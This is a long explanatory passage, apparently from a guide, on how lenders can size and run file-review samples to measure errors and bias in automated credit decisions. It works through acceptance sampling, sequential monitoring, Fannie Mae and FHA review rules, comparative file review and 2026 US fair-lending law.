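With 3,000 rejections, the correction reduces the sample from 457 to 397. It is appropriate if the lender wants to know how many of this month's 3,000 rejections were wrong. If the lender wants to know how reliable the software is in general, in order to predict next month's errors, it should review the full 457, because the 3,000 rejections are then a sample of the decisions the software might make.

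| Expected error rate | Margin (percentage points) | Files | Files after correction for 3,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | ±2 | 280 | 256 |
| 3% | ±1 | 1,118 | 815 |
| 5% | ±2 | 457 | 397 |
| 5% | ±1 | 1,825 | 1,135 |
| 50% | ±2 | 2,401 | 1,334 |

Before the correction, halving the margin takes four times as many files. As the table also shows, the lender has to enter the error rate it is trying to find, so it usually uses the rate from last month or a small pilot sample. If it plans for 5% and the true rate turns out to be 10%, its 457 files will give a margin of about 2.8 points instead of two. Some planners avoid guessing by entering 50%, the rate at which results vary most, but few lenders would pay for 2,401 reviews to measure a rate they expect to be near 3%.

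The margin of error also has to suit the expected error rate. A margin of two percentage points either way is useful when the rate is around 5%, but nearly useless around 1%, because the range then runs from no errors to three times the expected number. To measure a 1% rate to within half a point, the lender would need to sample 1,522 files, or 1,214 if it drew them from its 6,000 automated approvals.

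This formula is meant for planning a sample. It is a poor way to calculate the confidence interval from the results, because it assumes that errors are common enough for the sample's error rate to vary symmetrically around the true rate. With nine errors in 300 files, it gives 3% plus or minus 1.9 points, or 1.1% to 4.9%. With no errors, it gives 0% plus or minus 0 points.

An exact interval covers the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. For nine errors in 300 files, the exact 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 5.6%. If the true rate were 1.4%, only 2.5% of samples would contain nine or more errors, and if it were 5.6%, only 2.5% would contain nine or fewer. The interval is a little wider than the round figures of 1.5% and 5.5% in earlier examples, and it extends further above 3% than below it. For the month's 3,000 rejections, it corresponds to about 40 to 170 wrongful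 rejections, and the true number is 90.

### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

Many lenders set their samples as a share of decisions, most often 10%. But a sample's precision depends mainly on the number of files in it, and the size of the caseload matters only through the finite population correction. A 10% sample therefore gives much more precise estimates at a lender with a large caseload than at one with a small caseload.

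| Decisions a month | Files in a 10% sample | Highest error rate compatible with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 45% |
| 500 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A lender that checks five of its 50 loans a month and finds nothing wrong has learned very little. Correcting for the small caseload hardly helps. If 21 of the 50 loans were bad, a random sample of five would still contain no bad loans more than 5% of the time. The largest lender in the table probably reviews more files than it needs to.

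The precision of a random sample depends much more on the number of files in it than on the share of decisions it covers. If the error rate is 3%, a sample of 300 files has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points when it is drawn from 3,000 decisions and 1.9 points when it is drawn from 300,000. The first sample covers 10% of decisions and the second covers 0.1%. A manager therefore has no reason to reject a sample just because it covers a small share of decisions, provided that the files were chosen at random.

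A small lender can get around the problem by combining its samples over a year. Five files a month make 60 a year, and if reviewers find no errors in them, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 45% to 4.9%. But a fault that starts in January may go unnoticed until the autumn, and the software may have changed during the year the figure covers.

### Deciding whether to act

Most managers want a rule for when to investigate. The obvious one is to investigate if the sample contains any error. With a sample of 299 files, this rule triggers an investigation 95% of the time when the true error rate is 1%.

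Suppose the lender considers an error rate of 0.5% tolerable because lowering it further would cost more than the errors do. A monthly sample of 299 files would then be free of errors only 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22), so a rule that raises an alarm at any error would do so in 78% of months in which nothing needed fixing. After about nine false alarms in a year, staff are unlikely to investigate the next alarm quickly.

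Manufacturers had the same problem when they inspected batches of parts, and they solved it with acceptance sampling. The inspector sets an acceptance number, which is the largest number of faulty items a sample may contain without the whole batch failing. For the lender, a batch is a month of automated decisions, and the lender investigates if the batch fails. The next table shows how often each rule triggers an investigation when reviewers check 299 files.

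| Acceptance number | Alarm at | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or more errors | 78% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2 or more | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 3 or more | 19% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 4 or more | 6% | 35% | 85% |
| 4 | 5 or more | 2% | 18% | 71% |

Raising the acceptance number reduces false alarms but lets more real problems through. To reduce both, the lender has to review more files. With 400 files and an acceptance number of four, the lender would investigate about 5% of the time if the true error rate were 0.5%, and 90% of the time if it were 2%. With 600 files and an acceptance number of six, it would investigate about 3% and 96% of the time, respectively.

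To choose among such plans, the lender must name two error rates, one it can tolerate and one it must detect. No plan can separate 0.5% from 0.6% at a reasonable cost, so at some rates between the two, the chance of an alarm will be close to even. The lender must also decide how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real problem. These are business and ethical choices, and statistics can only show how large a sample they require.

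An acceptance number applies to the overall error rate, and reviewers shouldn't use it to excuse a particular fault. If one file exposes a broken credit bureau feed, the lender should fix it the same day, even if the month's error count is still two below the alarm threshold.

### Fannie Mae's rule for loans

Lenders that sell home loans to Fannie Mae, a government-backed American mortgage company, must check a random sample of the loans they make. Under the current rule, *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), a lender may review 10% of its monthly loans, with a minimum of one, or draw a statistical sample calculated at 95% confidence, 2% precision and "a statistical statement of six months". Either way, it must review each selected file in full.

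Using a six-month period greatly reduces the number of files the lender has to review each month. For a margin of two percentage points and an expected error rate of 5%, the lender needs the 457 files worked out above. A six-month statement covers all the loans from that period, so the lender can spread the files across it and review about 77 a month. A three-month statement would require about 153 a month, and a one-month statement all 457. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023), a handbook of advice for lenders, recommended three months and noted that lenders with strong controls often used three months or one. Fannie Mae dropped that recommendation from its rules in April 2026, according to its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026).

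According to the 2023 handbook, lenders with up to 3,500 loans a year generally use the 10% method, and the statistical method suits larger lenders. The formula may explain that dividing line. If a lender expects errors in 2% of its loans, both methods require the same number of files at about 3,400 loans a year. The 10% method requires fewer files below that volume and more above it. A lender with 3,500 loans a year would review about 29 files a month under the 10% method. If all 29 were sound, its error rate could still be nearly 10%. After six clean months and 175 files, that upper limit would fall to 1.7%.

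The statistical method can produce very small samples at lenders that expect few errors. Suppose the invented lender expects 1% of its automated approvals to be wrong. The formula gives a sample of 96 files over six months, or 16 a month, although the lender makes 6,000 such approvals a month. At that error rate, the 16 files would contain no errors in 85% of months. If reviewers found two errors over the six months, the estimated error rate would be 2.1%, with an exact interval from 0.3% to 7.3%.

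In its handbook, Fannie Mae calls it "a notable misstep" to dismiss results that show only one or two defects, its word for errors in a loan, and advises lenders to set a minimum sample size. The interval supports that advice, since two errors in 96 files are compatible with an error rate seven times as high as the lender expected.

Lenders must also take separate samples of the loans they make and the loans they acquire from other firms. A single sample would consist mostly of loans from the larger group and could miss problems in the smaller one. Since April 2026, lenders with 100 or fewer third-party loans a year have been exempt. Little information is lost, because a 10% sample of those loans would be at most ten files a year.

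According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Part D, Ensuring Quality Control* (2025), lenders used to review one loan a year from each third-party originator, until monthly random sampling and targeted checks replaced this rule. One sound file a year is compatible with an error rate of up to 95% at that originator. The old reviews may have encouraged originators to be careful, but they could not measure how careful each one was.

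### Targeted reviews and target rates

Besides the random sample, lenders must choose some loans because they look risky, including loans that may involve fraud and loans on which the borrower stopped paying very early. Fannie Mae calls these discretionary selections and says they "supplement, but do not replace" the random sample. It calculates a lender's defect rate from the random sample alone.

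If the invented lender's 300 random rejections contain nine errors and a further 100 suspicious ones contain 20, the estimated error rate from the random files is 3%. Combining the two sets gives 29 errors in 400 files, or 7.3%. That figure does not describe any group of applicants, and it would rise or fall with the reviewers' skill at picking suspicious files. The 20 errors are still worth finding because the lender can correct them.

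The April 2026 changes, which lenders had to apply from July 2026, widened the difference between the two kinds of review. Only random reviews now require reverification, which means confirming what is in the file with employers, banks and other sources. The company also dropped the fixed 10% minimum for checks before a loan is paid out, so lenders can design those checks around their own risks, but it kept the minimum for the random sample after closing.

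Another change weakens the random sample as a check on automated lending. Lenders no longer have to reverify income data that came directly from a Fannie Mae-approved vendor. This saves reviewers from requesting the same data from the same company twice. But if the data are wrong, the software and the reviewer may now both rely on them, and a larger sample would not help.

In its *Quality Control Self-Assessment* (2025), a worksheet for lenders, Fannie Mae asks them to set a target defect rate as low as is reasonable after a formal comparison of costs and benefits. The target covers at least the most serious defects, those that make a loan ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. Lenders must compare their results with the target at least quarterly. This resembles acceptance sampling, but a target alone doesn't establish how far above it a sample's defect rate must be before chance becomes an unlikely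 explanation. If the target and the true rate are both 2%, about half of large samples will have a defect rate above 2%.

The worksheet also separates a gross defect rate, which includes defects the lender corrected before delivery, from a net rate, which excludes them. Suppose the invented lender's reviewers find nine errors in 300 files and correct four before delivery. The gross rate is 3% and the net rate is 1.7%. The net rate measures the errors that remain in the loans investors receive. The lender should use the gross rate to judge the software, because the software made all nine errors.

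### Rejected applications

All of this applies only to loans that the lender made. Fannie Mae buys loans, so it has good reason to worry about bad approvals and little reason to ask about people who never got a loan. If the invented lender followed the same rule, it would sample its approvals, which contain 60 errors a month, and ignore its denials, which contain 90.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the American agency that insures home loans against default, does make lenders review rejections. The agency belongs to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and the rule is in a chapter of the department's handbook, HUD's *V.A.2.b. Operational Compliance* (2015). Every month, lenders must review "a random statistical sample of rejected applications", and they have 90 days from the end of the month in which they made the decision. Reviewers check that

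- the reasons for the rejection were valid;
- an officer, underwriter or other senior person with enough authority agreed to it;
- the file documents compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending;
- the rejection violated nobody's civil rights.

The second check is a problem for automated lending because a rejection that no person had looked at would fail it, even if the applicant plainly didn't qualify.

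Under HUD's *FHA-Approved Lenders Audit Guidance* (2020), outside auditors also review a sample of a lender's rejected applications. If the lender rejected an applicant because of a score or a ratio, such as debt to income, the auditors check that the applicant received an individual review and whether the score accurately reflected the applicant's finances, including rent and loan payments.

The chapter sets no percentage, confidence level or margin for the sample of rejections. An older FHA handbook, described in National Mortgage Professional's *The Importance of Quality Control*, required lenders to review at least 10% of rejected applications or draw a statistical random sample. For a lender that rejects 20 people a month, 10% is two files, and finding both sound is still consistent with an error rate of up to 78%. At the invented lender, 10% of rejections would be 300 files, enough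 to detect the problem but not to measure it precisely.

The requirement to review rejections still seems to be in force. TENA's *FHA Updates Single Family Housing Policy Handbook* (2025) describes a revision in November 2025 as minor policy changes and technical edits. In June 2026, HUD cut several other checks, but the summary by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) lists no change to the review of rejections. Lenders no longer have to commission a second appraisal in the field for 10% of the loans they review, or search their repayment data for patterns of noncompliance. HUD justified dropping the data search partly by arguing that looking at the quality of loans is the most direct way to find weak controls. This makes file review more important for loans, and it was already the only check for rejected applicants because they leave no repayment data.

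### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

Every plan so far treats the sample as a single test, but the lender will draw a new one each month. Under the plan with 400 files and an alarm at five errors, a tolerable true error rate of 0.5% triggers the alarm about 5% of the time. If the rate stays at 0.5%, the chance of no alarm in 12 months is 0.948¹², or 53%. The lender therefore has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a 72% chance over two years.

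Pooling the files doesn't solve this if the lender keeps repeating the test. Suppose it adds each month's files to a growing total and each time runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Because the results overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly than it would with separate samples, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests. A lender that keeps testing long enough will eventually get an alarm even if the software is exactly as good as it should be.

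Lenders get more false alarms when they run many tests. A manager who checks 20 branches every month, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect one false alarm a month on average.

The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm near 5%, the lender can divide 5% by 12 and allow a false alarm rate of about 0.4% each month. With 400 files, that means raising the alarm at seven errors instead of five. This slows detection. If the error rate jumps to 2%, the stricter rule has a 69% chance of raising the alarm within a month, compared with 90% under the original rule, and needs two months to reach 90%.

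### Sequential monitoring

Sequential methods are designed for a lender that checks its results after every file. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s for wartime inspection. The lender again chooses a tolerable error rate (0.5%) and a rate it must not miss (2%). It then keeps a running score that starts at 1.

1. After each error, it multiplies the score by 4, because errors are four times as common at 2% as at 0.5%.
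2. After each sound file, it multiplies the score by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, because sound files are slightly less common at 2%.
3. If the score reaches 20, it raises the alarm.

With two errors in the first 300 files, the score would be about 0.17. With six it would be 47, and with nine it would be more than 3,000, so the wrongful rejections at the invented lender would set off this alarm in a typical first month.

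The threshold of 20 limits the total risk of a false alarm to 5%, however many files the lender reviews and however often it checks the score. When the true error rate is 0.5%, the next file multiplies the score by 4 with probability 0.005 and by 0.985 with probability 0.995, for an average of exactly 1. If 1,000 lenders with that error rate each start with a score of 1, their scores will therefore still total 1,000 on average after any number of files. If each lender stops when its score reaches 20, no more than 50 of them, or 5%, can be expected to get that far, because 51 scores of 20 would total more than 1,000 and no score can be negative.

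This version of the test ends only when there is an alarm, so it never leads to accepting the software. Wald's original also had a lower limit at which the inspector accepted the batch, and with both limits the lender can often decide early. For the same two error rates and about the same risks as the plan with 400 files, the two-limit test would need roughly 250 files on average if the true rate were 0.5%, and somewhat fewer if it were 2%. But if the lender started a new test every month, each test would carry its own 5% risk.

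A score that runs for years can become slow to respond to a rise in errors. After a good year with 300 files a month, it will typically have shrunk to less than a trillionth. If the credit bureau then changed its format and the error rate rose to 2%, the score would need more than eight months to reach 20. A score starting from 1 would need about 270 files on average, which is less than a month.

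A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by never letting the score fall below 1, so a long good record can't hide a new fault. The lender gives up the lifetime guarantee, because a score that keeps returning to 1 will eventually reach any threshold by chance. It instead chooses an average time between false alarms. With 300 files a month, it could set the threshold to give about one false alarm every five years on average and still detect a rise from 0.5% to 2% after about a month.

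This suits automated lending better than a fixed monthly test because the faults that worry lenders most, such as a broken data feed or a badly written new rule, begin on a particular day. It works only if reviewers take the files in random order and enter each result as they finish. If they leave the difficult files until Friday, the score will be too low until then.

The lender also shouldn't estimate the error rate from only the files reviewed before an alarm. Three errors in the first 20 files would push the score to 49 and give an apparent rate of 15%, but the alarm would have gone off at that point because the errors happened to come early. Reviewers can start looking for the cause at once and still finish the month's 300 files, from which the lender can calculate a rate and an interval in the usual way.

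## How sampled files can show bias

At the invented lender, 1.25% of automated rejections in group A are wrong, compared with 10% in group B. If the lender reviews a sample without looking at which group each applicant belongs to, it will learn only the overall error rate of 3%.

People who call a lender biased may mean that it approves one group less often than another, that it makes more mistakes about one group, or that it treats similar applicants from the two groups differently. A lender can do any one of these without the others, and detecting each one requires different evidence.

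### Approval rates, error rates and treatment

Suppose 7,500 of the invented lender's 9,000 automated decisions concern applicants from group A and the other 1,500 concern group B. The software rejects 2,400 applicants from group A and 600 from group B, so it approves 68% of group A and 60% of group B. If the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can find this gap by counting all its decisions, without opening any files. With this many decisions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even three percentage points.

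The count doesn't explain the gap. Applicants from group B may have lower incomes or more debt, or the software may be getting their applications wrong. The lender needs reviewed samples from both groups to find out how often the software is wrong. If the lender corrected all 90 wrongful rejections, the rejection rate would fall from 32% to 31.6% in group A and from 40% to 36% in group B. The gap would shrink from eight points to 4.4, so these errors account for a little less than half of it.

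A gap in error rates can arise even when the lender treats similar applicants alike. Suppose all 90 wrongful rejections come from payslips in a foreign format, which the software misreads one time in five. If 150 of the rejected applicants in group A and 300 in group B submitted such payslips, the software makes 30 errors in group A and 60 in group B. A rejection in group B is then eight times as likely to be wrong as one in group A, even though the software handles the same payslip the same way for everyone.

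Unequal treatment can also exist where reviewers find no errors. Suppose the policy limits debt payments to 36% of income. Staff who handle flagged cases approve some group A applicants at 38% but reject everyone in group B who is over the limit. Someone who reviews only the rejections will find no error in the group B files, because each applicant did exceed 36%. A reviewer can see the unequal treatment only by comparing the rejected files with the approved ones.

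### How many files a comparison needs

A random sample of 300 rejections from the invented lender will contain about 60 from group B and about 240 from group A. The expected number of errors is six in group B and three in group A. If reviewers find exactly those numbers, the estimated error rate for group B is 10%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 3.8% to 20.5%.

To plan a comparison, the lender chooses its power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The usual choice is 80%, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. If pA and pB are the two error rates, the number of files needed from each group is

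n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 1.25% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1023 / 0.00766, or about 105 files per group. For rates of 3% and 6%, it gives about 745. The second comparison needs about seven times as many files, even though one group's error rate is twice the other's.

Like the formula for a single rate, this one is unreliable when errors are rare. With 105 files from group A, the lender should expect 1.3 errors and will find none about a quarter of the time. Fisher's exact test uses the actual counts instead. With 105 files per group and a 2.5% risk of a false result in each direction, it detects the invented lender's gap about 75% of the time rather than 80%. A standard correction for small counts raises the sample sizes to about 127 and 810 files per group.

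The lender can do better with the same 300 files by drawing 150 from each group. Statisticians call each separately sampled group a stratum, and taking more than a proportional share from a small stratum is called oversampling.

| Sample of rejections | Files from group A | Files from group B | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 240 | about 60 | 75% |
| Equal samples | 105 | 105 | 75% |
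| Equal samples | 150 | 150 | 91% |

Sampling equal numbers of files from each group gives the same power as the simple random sample but requires 90 fewer files, which saves €1,800 at €20 a review. With 15 errors in 150 files from group B, the interval for that group's error rate also narrows, to between 5.7% and 16%.

Drawing equal samples from each group matters more when the gap between their rates is small. To tell a rate of 3% from one of 6%, a lender that samples at random would need about 2,780 files, which would take more than nine months at 300 reviews a month. With equal samples, it would need about 1,490 files, or five months of reviews.

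Oversampling makes the raw total misleading. The 300 files should contain about 17 errors, or 5.6%, because half the files come from a group that makes up only a fifth of rejections. To get the overall rate, the lender has to weight the groups by their real shares: 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 10% = 3%. The margin is about 1.7 points, slightly narrower than the 1.9 points from a simple random sample, because the extra files went to the group with more variable results. If both groups had an error rate of 3%, oversampling would widen the margin to about 2.3 points.

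All these figures are for reviewers who make no mistakes. If reviewers caught 70% of errors and objected to 2% of sound decisions, the lender would need about 240 files per group instead of 105. If reviewers missed more of the errors in one group than in another, a bigger sample would not remove the resulting distortion.

### When every file follows the policy

Suppose the invented lender's policy requires an income of at least €2,000 a month, however small the applicant's debts. In one month, this rule alone rejects 4% of applicants in group A (300 people) and 8% in group B (120 people). A reviewer opens one of the 120 files and finds that the recorded income of €1,900 matches the payslip and that the system applied the rule correctly. The decision passes, as would the other 119, so a larger sample would only produce more passes.

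These rejections are errors under the lender's definition only if a full and fair review could set the rule aside. Someone who checks compliance with the policy has no authority to do that.

The lender has to test the rule itself. It can rerun the month's applications without the income floor and count the rejections in each group. In this example, the rejection rate falls from 32% to 28% in group A and from 40% to 32% in group B, which halves the gap. If none of the 90 wrongful rejections involved the income floor and the lender corrected those as well, the rates would be 27.6% and 28%, which nearly closes the gap. File review would have uncovered only the part of the gap that came from errors.

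Reviewers can still help find such rules. If the review form lets them note that a decision followed policy but the rule looks unreasonable, analysts can count those notes by rule and by group to decide which rules to test first.

American lawyers call this kind of effect disparate impact: a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a good enough business reason. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another characteristic that the law bars lenders from using. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), which US bank regulators shared, gave examiners five conditions for spotting a possible disparate impact:

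1. The lender uses a specific policy or criterion.
2. Its wording is neutral between groups.
3. It harms one group so much more often that chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. Changing or ending it would reduce the difference.
5. It has no clear rationale, or an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

The procedures used a minimum income requirement as an example. They listed income level, unless measured against debt, among the factors whose rationale is generally unclear. Examiners would therefore have considered asking the invented lender to explain its rule. They usually would not have considered asking about a limit on debt relative to income, because it is plainly related to whether someone can repay. They also would not have considered asking about a gap in approval rates alone, because they could not trace it to a particular policy.

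The August 2025 version of the FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* keeps most of the 2009 text but omits the five conditions. An examiner who follows it will look for disparate treatment, which the income floor does not involve.

### Comparative file review

In a comparative file review, examiners set rejected applicants from one group beside similar approved applicants from another to look for unequal treatment. The approved applicants come from a control group, such as white applicants in a review for racial discrimination. The FDIC's examiners work roughly as follows:

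1. They choose a product, a stage of the process, such as the decision to approve or reject, and the two groups to compare.
2. They take the number of files from a published table and adjust it to the level of risk they have found.
3. They look for marginal cases, meaning applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified.
4. They take the reason the lender gave for each rejection and compare the applicant on that point with approved applicants from the control group.
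5. They check whether the lender helped some applicants to qualify but not others.
6. They ask the lender to explain any difference and test the explanation against other files.

Marginal cases matter because discretion has little effect elsewhere. Almost any lender would reject an applicant with no income and approve one with a large salary and no debts. A rejection is marginal if, for example, the applicant nearly met the requirement, the lender failed to ask for an obvious document, or another person could reasonably have judged the facts more favorably. A case can be marginal even if it looks hopeless at first. An applicant with debts at 50% of income, against a guideline of 36%, may have enough savings to pay off the excess, or part-time earnings that the lender left out.

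Marginal approvals are those in which the applicant barely met the standard, the lender waived a requirement, or the lender helped the applicant meet the standard.

The table gives the published sample sizes. "Protected group" stands for the applicants whose treatment the examiners are checking.

| Files to review | Number available | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve or reject** | | | |
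| Protected group, rejections | 5–50 | all | 50 |
| | 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| | over 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Control group, approvals | 20–50 | 20 | 50* |
| | 51–250 | 51 | 125* |
| | over 250 | 100 | 300* |
| **Loan terms** | | | |
| Protected group, approvals | 5–25 | all | 25 |
| | 26–100 | 26 | 50 |
| | over 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Control group, approvals | 20–50 | 20 | 50* |
| | 51–250 | 40 | 75* |
| | over 250 | 60 | 100* |

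\* Or five times the protected group's sample, if that is smaller.

In a month when the invented lender rejected 600 applicants from group B and approved 5,100 from group A, examiners would read 75 to 150 of the rejections and 100 to 300 of the approvals. They choose the files by judgement rather than at random, so the review can't produce an error rate for either group. It doesn't need one, because even one pair of nearly identical applicants with opposite results calls for an explanation.

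Suppose examiners find that a lender rejected a group B applicant because debt payments took 38% of income, but approved three group A applicants at 37%, 39% and 40%. The lender replies that all three were existing customers. The examiners then ask whether being a customer ever helped applicants from group B, and whether lacking an account ever counted against applicants from group A. If the lender can't show either, the treatment still appears unequal.

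The appendix deals with other common defences in the same way. A lender may call two decisions close calls only if the applicants had different strengths and weaknesses. If it claims that its decisions were simply inconsistent, it must produce files in which the inconsistency also favoured the protected group. If it says staff didn't know an applicant's ethnicity, examiners assume they did whenever an ordinary person would have recognised it from the surname.

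This method dates from a time when people made most lending decisions. Software normally gives two applicants the same answer if it receives identical data for both, so in automated lending a reviewer should compare how the data was produced and what people did afterwards. For example, a language model that classifies deposits from senders with non-English names as foreign could count a regular payment as income for one applicant and flag a similar one for another. A reviewer could see the difference by comparing the two sets of bank statements, even though the software applied the same policy to both.

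Bias can also show in overrides, where a person departs from the score. Suppose a reviewer in the flagged queue approves a group A applicant with a 12% estimated chance of default, above the cut-off of 10%, because the applicant has spent 15 years with one employer. FDIC examiners would look for group B applicants whom the lender rejected with estimates of 12% or less and check whether any had been with one employer as long. They make the opposite comparison for group B applicants whom staff rejected despite a passing score.

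Examiners may reuse a lender's own review. The review must cover decisions from the past two years, concern the same product and groups, and compare files on the stated reasons for rejection. The lender may have picked the files at random or concentrated on marginal cases. To check the data, examiners recheck 10% of the files in each group, up to 50. If a lender reviewed 250 files from the control group and 75 from the protected group, examiners would recheck 25 and seven, respectively.

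The invented lender's random sample of 300 rejections would fall short of this standard. It contains about 60 files from group B, below the minimum of 75. It also contains no approvals, so reviewers could not compare rejected applicants with approved ones.

### Second-review programmes

A lender that knows its rejections of group B applicants are often wrong might have a person check every one before it takes effect. If a review costs €20 and an error costs €400, the reviews would prevent errors worth twice what the reviews cost. But the lender would be using group membership to decide whose rejections get reviewed, which is close to what anti-discrimination law forbids.

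The FDIC allows such a programme if it only ensures that the lender applies its standards fairly and uniformly. Reviewers may compare a proposed rejection of someone from a protected group with approvals of similarly qualified people from the control group, but they may not apply easier terms. If the lender says the programme is meant to apply different standards to a racial group, examiners treat that statement as open evidence of discrimination. They also treat a programme as an apparent violation if a comparison of files shows that the lender held applicants in the second review to a different standard from other applicants.

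A reviewer at the hypothetical lender could lawfully correct a misread payslip and approve the applicant. But the reviewer would be applying a dual standard if they approved a group B applicant with debts at 40% of income when the lender holds group A applicants to a 36% limit.

Even a careful programme may be unfair to group A, which has 30 wrongful rejections a month that nobody would be looking for. The lender could instead choose files by the cause of the errors, such as a foreign payslip or a very short credit history. In the payslip example, it would review 450 files instead of 600 and catch all 90 errors, including the 30 in group A. This costs less and avoids sorting applicants by group, but the lender first has to know the cause, which it may learn only by comparing samples from the two groups.

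### When the lender does not know an applicant's race

Every comparison so far requires the lender to know who belongs to group B. American mortgage lenders generally have to collect data on race, ethnicity and sex. For most other consumer loans, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about race, except in a self-test, a study that checks the lender's own compliance.

A lender that asks for this information in a self-test must tell applicants that they do not have to answer, that it is collecting the data to monitor its compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on their answers. The FDIC's checklist also includes whether the lender keeps the answers apart from the loan files, which also keeps them from influencing reviewers. If many applicants decline to answer, the ones who answer may not be typical.

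The law also bars examiners from demanding the findings of a self-test, which creates data that the lender did not already have. The FDIC calls an ordinary review of existing files a self-evaluation, and examiners may ask to see it. The invented lender's monthly samples would count as self-evaluations. A cautious lender therefore has a reason not to compare groups at all, although a sound self-evaluation can also shorten an examination.

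Without direct data on race, analysts usually estimate it from the applicant's surname and address. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on both. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the other 60% belong to group A, and members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60 that the applicant belongs to group B. Multiplying by three for the neighbourhood gives 120 to 60, or a 67% chance. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

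Mistakes in the proxy usually make a gap between groups look smaller, for example when the proxy labels 80% of group B correctly but also places 10% of group A in group B.

| Rejections | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled group A | 2,280 | 39 | 1.7% |
| Labelled group B | 720 | 51 | 7.1% |

The ratio between the two error rates appears to be about four to one, instead of eight to one. These figures assume that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If all 60 people wrongly rejected in group B were among the 120 members whom the proxy had placed in group A, the result would reverse, with an error rate of 3.8% for those labelled A and 0.4% for those labelled B. A milder version of this extreme case is plausible, because members of group B who have surnames unusual for the group or live in mixed neighbourhoods may also have different credit histories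 from the rest.

A proxy can be accurate enough to show that a large gap deserves attention, but it can't establish which group an individual applicant belongs to, so it is better suited to comparing rates than to matching pairs of files. A lender can test the proxy on a product for which applicants have reported their own group, such as mortgages, though its accuracy may differ for applicants for other loans.

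The legal position of proxies has also become less certain. In its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes that some commenters asked it to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use proxy analysis to assess their own compliance.

### US law on disparate impact in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers almost every kind of loan. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its results. The CFPB removed that test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it works as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending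 to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the Act. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics and, in the agency's reading, does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action. The agency also worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race when writing their policies, to avoid being sued over the results.

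Opponents answer that the Act's wording supports an effects test and that Congress intended one. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives. Many opponents also argue that the test matters more now that complex software makes lending decisions, because software may cause harm that nobody intended. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects, so the CFPB's reading may not be final.

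Two lawsuits could bring the question before the courts. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, which Rouzer (2026) wrote for the National Consumer Law Center. The Center represents them with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this suit as the second challenge.

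Home loans have stronger protection because they also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that decision by changing its regulations. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its rules on such claims and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, when that plan was still only a proposal, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

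Federal agencies have largely stopped looking for disparate impact, whatever the courts may decide. Venable notes that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used the concept in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August.

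If the invented lender made car loans in the United States, its income floor would therefore be lawful under the current Regulation B unless someone could show that the lender meant it to disadvantage group B. The same floor on mortgages could still lead to a claim under the Fair Housing Act. Group B's 10% error rate would not prove intent, though a lender that had measured the gap and done nothing might find intent harder to deny.

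In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that the company had not tested its models for such effects. A reviewer who opened one of those files could have confirmed that the college's default rate was correct and passed the decision. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair results, which means analysing how their inputs affect whole groups of applicants.

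## Dividing review time between flagged and random cases

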